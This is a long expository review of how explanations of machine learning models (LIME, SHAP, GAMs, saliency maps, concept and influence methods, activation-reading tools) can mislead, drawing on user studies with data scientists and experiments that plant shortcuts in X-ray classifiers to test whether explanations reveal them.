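# Making explanations of machine learning models more reliable for the people who use them

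## What explanations of a model are and how they go wrong

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a loan application, a chest X-ray or a question typed into a chatbot, and returns a score, a label or text. The larger models contain millions or billions of fitted numbers, and even the people who built them cannot tell from those numbers why one applicant scored 0.60 and another 0.35. An explanation is an account of what in the input, the training data or the model's internal calculations led to the output. Most people who want explanations are practitioners, meaning those who build, audit or make decisions with a model, such as data scientists, fraud analysts and doctors.

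Not every model needs explaining. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of postal code sorting, which people accept without explanation because errors matter little or because long use has shown that it works. They argue that explanations are needed when a system's goals have not been fully specified. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender's notion of fairness may be too abstract to put into code. An explanation can help a person notice what the formal goal left out, provided the explanation is right and the person reads it correctly.

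Most explanations in use are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is trained. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly. Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as the one that led a bank to refuse a loan, while a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour.

### Scores for each part of the input

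A feature is one piece of the input, such as an income, a word or a pixel. A feature attribution scores how much each feature contributed to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation is a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

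Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input by switching some features off (in a text, by deleting words) and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, using a limited number of features and giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task.

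Shapley values divide the credit by a different rule, from a 1953 result in game theory about sharing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and debt, and scores an applicant 0.20 with neither known, 0.35 with only income known, 0.30 with only debt known and 0.60 with both. What each feature adds depends on which is revealed first, so the method averages over both orders.

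| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.175 |

The two averages sum to 0.40, which is the whole difference between 0.20 and 0.60. Income alone adds 0.15 and debt alone adds 0.10; the remaining 0.15 appears only when the model has both, and the rule splits it equally. For any number of features the formula is

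$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that excludes feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With two features, it equals one half for each of the two possible groups, so the formula gives the plain averages in the table.

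In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used this formula to build SHAP, now a widely used family of methods and software. They proved that, for a given definition of $v$, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Shapley values can take a lot of computation because even twenty features have just over a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. For some kinds of model, it can calculate them exactly.

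Defining "known" is harder, because most models cannot run with the income left blank. The software can fill the blank with incomes drawn from other applicants, whatever else is in this applicant's file, or it can average only over applicants who resemble this one in the features already known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two methods generally agree only if the features are independent of each other. Income and debt rarely are, so the first method can give the model combinations of features that real applicants are very unlikely to have.

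For images, the scores usually take the form of a saliency map, a copy of the picture in which brighter areas mattered more. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presents an early version that highlights the parts of one image that distinguish a given class. Many such maps are calculated using a derivative, which measures how much the score for "cat", for example, would change if a pixel changed slightly.

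### Concepts and training examples

Because people don't think in pixels, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) measures how much a concept, such as stripes, matters to a whole class, such as zebras. An analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. The network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) differ between the two sets, and a simple linear classifier finds the direction that separates them. That direction represents "striped". The analyst then shifts the activations of each zebra picture slightly in that direction and counts the share of pictures for which the zebra score rises. Random pictures also yield a direction, though a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a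 concept only if its results are consistent.

Other methods trace a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, score each training example by how a prediction would change if that example had been missing from training. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long, so they estimate the change from the slope and curvature of the model's training error. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a sign convention in which a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Even a training image correctly labeled "7" can hurt the recognition of another 7 if the model represents the two very differently.

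### Models simple enough to read

A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up separate contributions from each feature:

$$f(X) = \beta_0 + f_1(X_1) + \dots + f_p(X_p)$$

Each $f_j$ depends on only one feature, so its plot is a curve. *DNAMite* (2024) calls a model "glass-box" if a set of simple plots describes it completely. It contrasts such models with SHAP and LIME, which only approximate the model they explain. A common modern version, the explainable boosting machine, builds each curve from many small decision trees. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) shows one such curve from a model of deaths in intensive care, where predicted risk is high for patients with poor blood oxygenation and low for those with the highest oxygenation.

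A model whose curves are easy to read can still be a poor guide to treatment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a generalized additive model (GAM), with added terms for some pairs of features, that predicts deaths from pneumonia. In its plots, a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk. Doctors would expect the reverse, and the usual interpretation is that hospitals treated asthma patients more intensively, so fewer of them died.

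### What language models write, and what others read inside them

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it writes out beforehand. The model generates this text the same way it generates the answer, and the text is not guaranteed to report what drove the answer. But it often implies something about how the model behaves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats an explanation of a language model as a claim that people can test by changing the prompt, and leaves aside what happens inside the network. Suppose a chatbot recommends the cheaper of two laptops and gives the user's tight budget as the reason. If it recommends the same laptop after someone deletes the budget from the prompt, the stated reason looks doubtful but is not refuted, since another reason might also have been sufficient.

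Activation-reading tools turn a language model's internal activations into features or sentences that a person can read. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into a few components from a large learned dictionary, and a person or another model then names each component by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to answer questions about activations. In their simplest example, this model receives activations from a film review, but not the review itself, and is asked whether the sentiment is positive.

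*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that bring the rebuilt activation close to the original. When Claude, Anthropic's model, was given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written the second line. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but also warns that the descriptions can be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

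Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to judging a description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. A good reconstruction shows that the description holds enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the description is true, much as a shelf mark can lead a librarian to the right book without describing its plot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not require the text to have any meaningful relation to the activation, and they check their findings by other means. In the rhyme example, they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted the change back into numbers, added it to Claude's activations and looked at how the verse ended. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal link, but argue that the experiments don't settle what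 the activation represents, which could be a belief or just a leaning towards one output.

### Faithful is not the same as convincing

That dispute involves a distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which applies to every kind of explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will produce plausible text whether or not that text reflects how the model works. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasons.

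People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be faithful without looking sensible. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth, or independently known right answers: which features determine the outcome in the world, and which features influence the model. The asthma curve is valuable to someone checking the model because it accurately shows that the model has learned something false about the world.

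Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" need to be checked. Researchers had treated the attention weights in neural networks, which set how much the network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on this. The curves of a GAM are a more reliable explanation because they are the model's actual calculation. For other models, an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which task and for which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

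### Three places where an explanation can fail

An explanation method can misdescribe the model. LIME fits a straight line, which cannot describe a model that curves sharply even among close neighbours of the input. LIME also cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, because it explains images by hiding patches, and no combination of patches represents the colour of the whole picture. Saliency maps miss a feature that has already pushed the score as high as it will go, because a slight change in that feature no longer affects the score. The remedy is to test methods on cases where someone already knows the right answer, then repair or drop the methods that get it wrong. Researchers can create such cases by using artificial data, planting a shortcut in the training set, training a particular behaviour into a language model or,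 more loosely, editing a prompt and watching the answer.

Even when the method is sound, the report can hide its error or its assumptions. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run may give somewhat different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A bar chart with one bar per feature doesn't show this uncertainty, or how the software filled in the "unknown" features, a choice that can make two methods disagree about the same prediction. Reporting an error range around each score and the choices behind it would fix this. Ribeiro and colleagues already suggested showing users an estimate of how faithful each explanation is.

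Finally, the reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate and fully documented explanation. In the loan example, income has a score of 0.225. An applicant might think this means a pay rise would lift her score, but 0.225 measures the difference between knowing her current income and not knowing it. It doesn't show how a different income would affect her score. Data scientists make mistakes with these tools too. A busy analyst may skip the reasoning and treat any explanation as a sign that the model is right, and so accept wrong outputs, which is called over-reliance. Remedies change the display and the way people work, for example by asking them to commit to a judgement before they see the model's.

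Fixing one problem with an explanation does little to fix the others. A method can give a narrow error range and still measure something other than what drove the model. Displaying an unfaithful explanation more clearly may even do harm by making it more convincing.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by how close they come to real use. The tests that take the least effort involve no people. A researcher computes a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses or how often a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the original model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that matching outputs can mislead. Suppose applicants with high incomes nearly always have low debts. An explanation based only on income will then reproduce almost every output of a model that uses only debt, so it will score very well despite naming the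 wrong feature.

At the next level, people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would produce a different output. Lay volunteers can do these tasks, which lowers the cost and allows larger samples. Choosing between explanations mostly measures how plausible they seem, while predicting the output at least requires the explanation to contain usable information about the model.

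The most demanding tests have real users do their real task with the explanations, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing how much the explanations help with how much human-written ones would. Such experiments are expensive and take up specialists' time, but they directly measure how well the system serves its purpose. They do not measure faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, even though the highlighting has no connection to how the model reached its answer.

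Doshi-Velez and Kim want the levels of evaluation to inform one another, so that a stand-in such as brevity counts as evidence only after experiments with people show that shorter explanations help.

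## Data scientists reading SHAP and GAM plots

Data scientists build models for a living, so they should be the people best able to read explanation plots. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their daily work, and identified six common problems. They then built these problems into an exercise using a public dataset from the 1994 US census, with a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They watched eleven data scientists explore it. Six used plots of a GAM, and the other five used SHAP plots of a LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees and is too complicated to read directly. Everyone had a printed tutorial on their tool.

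| Problem | How the researchers introduced it | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced age with the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included two features that both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four crude bands | 3 of 11 |
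| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Most participants caught the last two problems, which the questions made almost obvious. Far fewer noticed the four hidden in the data, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

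Some participants saw evidence of the problem with the missing ages but explained it away. Because 38 had been filled in for so many high earners, the model's predicted income spiked at that age. One GAM user saw the spike and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the same faulty data and took its agreement with the plot as confirmation. Some participants reasoned that a popular public tool must be doing something right. Two instead lost trust in the tools, and one of them implied that SHAP plots were too hard to read by eye.

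### What 197 data scientists made of the plots

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real plots. The rest saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

The GAM users answered more of the factual questions correctly (such as which feature was the third most important), felt more confident that they understood the plots, and reported less mental effort than the SHAP users. Rearranging the names made both groups doubt that the model was reasonable, and GAM users doubted it more.

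However, few people objected because of that doubt. Participants' ratings of the model's readiness for deployment did not differ significantly between the real and rearranged plots, or between the tools, and about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not. One participant said the rearranged SHAP plots made "actual sense" and explained them with a story about education and marriage. Another, who saw the real plots, approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are likely to inherit.

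The researchers also asked what the score axis on each plot meant. For explanations of a single prediction, 5.6% of participants described it accurately and another 16.4% gave a partly accurate answer. For the plots of a single feature, the figures were 1.9% and 7.5%. About half misunderstood the axis completely, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction, and most of the others just repeated the axis title. These percentages combine the two tools, but even if every accurate answer came from a GAM user, only about one in nine GAM users would have understood the axis on the single-prediction plots. People can evidently rank the bars by length without knowing what they represent.

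More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. That is a correlation from an exploratory analysis, so it doesn't show that training would have the same effect.

### Replacing the explanation with a readable model

The GAM users' advantage seems to support the argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should give up post hoc explanations and use models that people can read directly. Rudin reasons that any explanation simpler than the model has to be wrong somewhere, and users usually can't tell where. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while naming the wrong feature. For example, it could attribute a rearrest model's predictions to race when the model uses only age and criminal history, which both correlate with race.

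Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it much more. She also notes that a model with three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict rearrest. The census exercise fits her argument, since the GAM was right 90.7% of the time on new data and the LightGBM model 90.4%.

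A readable model can turn a common misreading into a correct one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor using a model of heart disease. She looks at a SHAP dependence plot, which plots the SHAP value for age against each patient's age. The values rise with age, so she concludes that her patient would get a higher risk score if he were older. In one of the paper's examples, the score actually falls. The prediction depends on the sum of the SHAP values for all the features, and the plot shows only those for age. Changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP value for another feature, such as chest pain during exercise, if the model treats that symptom differently in older people. This cannot happen in a purely additive model, because each SHAP value depends only on its own feature and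 equals that feature's curve, apart from a constant. The doctor's natural reading is then correct, without her having to learn anything new.

The planted problems, however, were in the data, and the model had learned them. The GAM really did have a spike at 38, and a GAM user accepted it without knowing why it was there. A readable model makes such a spike visible, but someone still has to ask where it came from. A readable model also doesn't stop people from treating facts about the model as facts about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes business researchers who took SHAP values as evidence of which smartphone features customers prefer. People can make the same mistake with a GAM curve, as the pneumonia model's low risk for asthma patients shows.

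Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether 200 people would misread accurate explanations of two readable models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Each explanation came with one statement that participants could judge from it and one that they could not. For instance, a chart of overall feature importance shows how much weight body mass index has in a diabetes model, but not whether a higher index raises the predicted risk. With these charts, 68% of participants were right about the statement they could judge. They did much worse at recognising that the other could not be judged, and those who gave an answer anyway were more confident than those who recognised this. Explanations that were easier to understand were also easier to over-interpret. Most of the participants knew little about machine learning, so data scientists might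 do better.

It is also unclear how much of the GAM's advantage in 2020 came from the model, because the two tools drew their plots differently, and that alone can matter a great deal. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, surveyed 818 people, nearly all non-experts, about a loan model. In the part of the study that compared six existing displays, they kept the order and size of the feature contributions the same wherever a display reported them. Average comprehension scores still ranged from 23.0 to 41.2. SHAP's waterfall plot, which stacks labelled bars, scored 39.7. Curves showing how the prediction changes with one feature, much like the curves of a GAM, scored only 23.9. These scores are weak evidence against GAMs, since the questions asked which features pushed the decision and in which direction, which suits bars, but they do weaken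 the 2020 result as evidence for GAMs.

### Settling for a good-enough reading

Harmanpreet Kaur, who led the 2020 study, used the same census data again with a different team in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024). They suspected that the cause was bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. An attractive plot might encourage this by giving them such an answer immediately. The team hoped that interactive tools, which let users edit a person's details and watch the prediction change, would slow people down.

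In the study, 119 practitioners each used one of five randomly assigned set-ups. One had no ready-made explanations, two had static plots (GAM in one, SHAP in the other), and two had interactive tools built on the same models (Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard for the GAM, Google's What-If Tool for SHAP). Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which change would move a person into the high-income group, and could open a hint for each.

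| | No ready-made plots | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Interactive GAM tool | Interactive SHAP tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints opened (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |

People with explanation tools finished far sooner than people without them but scored about 17 percentage points lower. Interactivity raised the effort without improving the answers, and one user described the What-If Tool as "extremely burdensome to navigate".

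Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would average 40%, which makes the scores look even worse. It also complicates Kaur and colleagues' account, because people who barely engaged with the task would score about the same as people who settled for a plausible answer. In support of their account, they report that the wrong but plausible answers were mainly the ones a glance at the plot would suggest.

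The group without ready-made plots could still write code to produce explanations, and some of the hints contained code or a finished plot. The experiment therefore compared explanations that people had to seek out with explanations they were given. The result supports the idea that effort matters, but it gives no reason to think that people would do better with no explanations at all.

The GAM's lead over SHAP had nearly vanished, at 44% against 42%. With groups of about 25, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. But the questions had also changed, from reading values off a plot to drawing conclusions about the model, and the GAM's earlier advantage may not extend to the new ones. More experienced participants gave only slightly fewer answers that merely looked right on the plot. Accurate participants tended to be less confident and more suspicious of the data. Kaur and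 colleagues suggest designing tools that require moderate effort, an idea close to the forced reflection that other researchers have built into decision aids.

### Tutorials, text and documentation

Neither experiment compared people with and without a tutorial, but in the 2020 survey most participants could not explain an axis even with access to a standard tutorial. Expert users have had similar trouble with newer tools. In the evaluation of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for plotting how features act together, all participants had extensive machine learning experience. They all struggled with the display of interactions, and only some eventually felt that they understood it. The experts who tried *XALIGN* (2026) found its attribution panel fairly easy to read but struggled to work out why the model had made a particular prediction, and they suggested adding a summary in words.

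Language models can now write such summaries, but the evidence on whether they help is mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an earlier study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found narratives of SHAP values more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Their measured understanding of the model also tended to improve greatly. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit, but it used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. In one task, the language models judged how far a forecast of a household's electricity use was likely to be off. They were right 42% of the time with the data, SHAP values and accuracy figures, and 39% of the time when a written narrative was added, a difference well within chance. Across five tasks, the narratives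 never improved accuracy but did raise confidence, and a control with uninformative text suggested that the mere presence of text caused the rise. The study by Martens and colleagues is better evidence about human readers, though not about data scientists.

A simpler aid is to print more information on the plot itself. In a controlled comparison, Kaufman and colleagues found that readers understood more when each feature's contribution was stated explicitly than when they had to infer it from a curve. Günther and colleagues propose also attaching an "explanation card" that states which conclusions are safe. For the heart disease model, the software takes a group of similar patients, varies each one's age with everything else fixed, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the SHAP plot mark the largest and smallest changes. If they are far apart, the doctor knows not to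 use the plot to judge how a change in age would affect the prediction.

The provider must state the limits on the card, so the doctor doesn't need to know them already. Günther and colleagues support the card with proofs and worked examples, which establish that the warnings are sound but not that a busy reader will heed them. The dotted lines also give readers one more thing to interpret, and in 2020 most data scientists could not explain the plot's axis.

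## X-ray classifiers trained to rely on a hospital tag

In the census exercises, the plots showed the problems, but people overlooked them or explained them away. An explanation can also fail to show a problem at all. Researchers have found that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite that case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag that appears in some of the X-rays, and they ask whether explanations would lead her to discover this.

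To have a known right answer, Adebayo and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves.

### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

One task was to judge bone age from an X-ray of the hand. The training set had 12,282 images in five groups, from infancy to after puberty. In one version, the researchers pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto the pre-puberty images only. In other versions, they added a pair of vertical stripes to those images or blurred their backgrounds. They planted the same three signals in knee X-rays and in photographs of ten dog breeds. For each condition, they trained five models from different random starting points.

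A network trained on tagged images might still learn from the bones, so the next step was to measure how much each model relied on the tag. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for an untagged image $x$, let $x^{+}$ be the same image with the tag pasted on, and let $j$ be the class that had the tag in training. The spurious score is

$$P\bigl(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

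The researchers take untagged X-rays that the model puts in an age group other than pre-puberty, add the tag, and measure the share that switch to pre-puberty. A model counts as relying on the shortcut if this share, its score, is above 0.85. A clean model must score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

Anyone who already suspects the tag can test it without an explanation, by pasting it onto some images and seeing whether the predictions change. Zhou, Booth and colleagues also point this out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They add that for almost any real dataset, people can't list every possible artefact beforehand, which is why practitioners turn to explanations.

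### Four comparisons between saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues then produced saliency maps for both kinds of model, on images with and without the tag. They compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, which is 1 for identical pictures. In the table, $S$ is the SSIM, $E_{s}$ and $E_{c}$ are the maps from the shortcut model and the clean model, and $G$ is the ideal map for the shortcut model, which highlights only the tag. The figures are for the tag in the bone-age task and the plain gradient method, which scores each pixel by the size of the derivative.

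| Measure | Symbols | A good method scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut detection | $S(E_{s}(x^{+}),\, G)$ | High | 0.65 |
| Cause for concern | $S(E_{s}(x),\, E_{c}(x))$ | Low | 0.37 |
| False alarm | $S(E_{c}(x^{+}),\, E_{s}(x^{+}))$ | Low | 0.51 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | $S(E_{c}(x^{+}),\, G)$ | Low | 0.56 |

The paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. On that scale, 0.65 means the shortcut model's map of a tagged X-ray is moderately similar to the ideal one. An engineer who has a tagged image and looks at the tag will probably see it highlighted in the map.

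She will probably see much the same thing even if the model is clean. The two models' maps of tagged X-rays are moderately alike (0.51), although only one of the models relies on the tag. The clean model's maps score 0.56 for closeness to the ideal, only 0.09 below those of the model that relies on the tag. For the dog photographs, the clean model's maps are closer to the ideal (0.76) than the shortcut model's (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model depends on it.

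Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient calculation to keep only positive signals, had the best detection score for the bone-age tag, 0.81. It also scored 0.75 for cause for concern and 0.61 for false alarm against the ideal map. It produces similar maps for both models, and both include the tag. Earlier work had shown that such maps hardly depend on what the network's higher layers have learned.

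All four attribution methods tested failed to detect the blur. Detection scores for bone age fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, even though the researchers knew exactly where the blur was.

### Weak similarity, but to what?

The cause-for-concern measure represents the engineer's actual position, in which she has only untagged X-rays and does not suspect a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from its value of 0.37 that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. This is an odd conclusion, because the measure is a similarity, and 0.37 is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, which means that the two models' maps differ. Taken alone, the value suggests that the tag has somewhat affected the explanations of images that don't contain it.

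The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. The engineer has one model and one set of maps, with no clean version of the model for comparison. If she had a clean version, she would use it. She would therefore have to recognise a map of an untagged hand as abnormal on its own. Any difference between the maps of a clean model and hers might not come from the tag, since two clean models trained from different random starting points can also produce different maps. None of the four measures compares two clean models, so the figures can't separate the effect of the tag from this ordinary variation.

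Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) make a comparison close to the missing one in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, each from a different starting point. They then used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to tell, from a single explanation, which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. The classifier's test accuracy is the divergence score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Quirks of individual models can't raise the score much because the classifier wasn't trained on explanations from the test models.

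The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as it can be, its average error $\ell$, measured in bits, satisfies

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 when their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers were seldom good enough for the approximation to hold, so the authors report plain accuracy. They used two sets of computer-generated images, flat shapes (dSprites) and solid objects (3dshapes), and three shortcuts: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture.

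| Images and shortcut | Saliency maps | Influential training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Solid objects, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Solid objects, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Solid objects, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score was better than guessing. For solid objects with the square, the classifier was right every time, even on images that had no square and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in such maps that a person could have used. So the two kinds of model do differ, at least on simple images, but people may not be able to see the differences.

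This is a weaker rebuttal than the paper's subtitle, *Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations*, suggests. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 models whose status they knew, and they trained a separate classifier for each shortcut. The engineer has no such collection of models, and to build one she would have to know which shortcut to plant. A classifier trained on many kinds of shortcut might recognise a new kind, which would be far more useful, but the researchers didn't test that in these experiments.

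Cardozo and colleagues also object, with good reason, that the earlier measures are hard to interpret. In their trials, maps of pure noise scored at least 0.96 on all three measures, whereas Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity close to zero for pairs of random images. The index contains small constants whose influence depends on the scale of the pixel values, which may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, "weak" and "moderate" don't mean the same thing across implementations.

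### Concepts, training examples and 200 participants

The X-ray study tested two other kinds of explanation in the same way. For TCAV, the concept method of Kim and colleagues, a radiologist marked six parts of the hand and wrist that doctors inspect when judging bone age. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes to the list of concepts, TCAV showed that the shortcut model depended on them and did not falsely flag the clean model, but it failed to detect the blur. With only the anatomical concepts on the list, a statistical test found no difference between the two models, so the engineer would have had to think of adding the tag herself.

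Another technique cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts, so people don't have to propose concepts themselves. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images examined and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Influence functions rank training images by how much they affected a prediction. They also worked when the researchers applied them to a tagged image, because the top-ranked training images for a shortcut model then included more tagged ones. But all the tagged training images belonged to the pre-puberty class, so more of the top-ranked images also shared the test image's class. Some researchers treat that overlap as a sign of a good explanation. Here it rose because the model relied on the tag, so it could have falsely reassured the engineer.

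Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw the models' predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. One kind was SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings, with asterisks for those the paper marks as statistically significant.

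| Explanation | Not told, clean model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, clean model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were warned about the shortcut and used TCAV rejected the shortcut model, giving it a median rating of 2. SmoothGrad users who received the same warning stayed at the midpoint of the scale. The paper concludes that none of the methods worked without a warning.

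The ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations. Among people who had no warning, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut model one point lower than the clean one, while those with predictions alone rated the two equally. Something in the explanations may have bothered them. But a rating of 3 would not stop a deployment, and a one-point difference is weak evidence. The group with a warning and predictions alone gave the shortcut model a median rating one point higher than the clean one.

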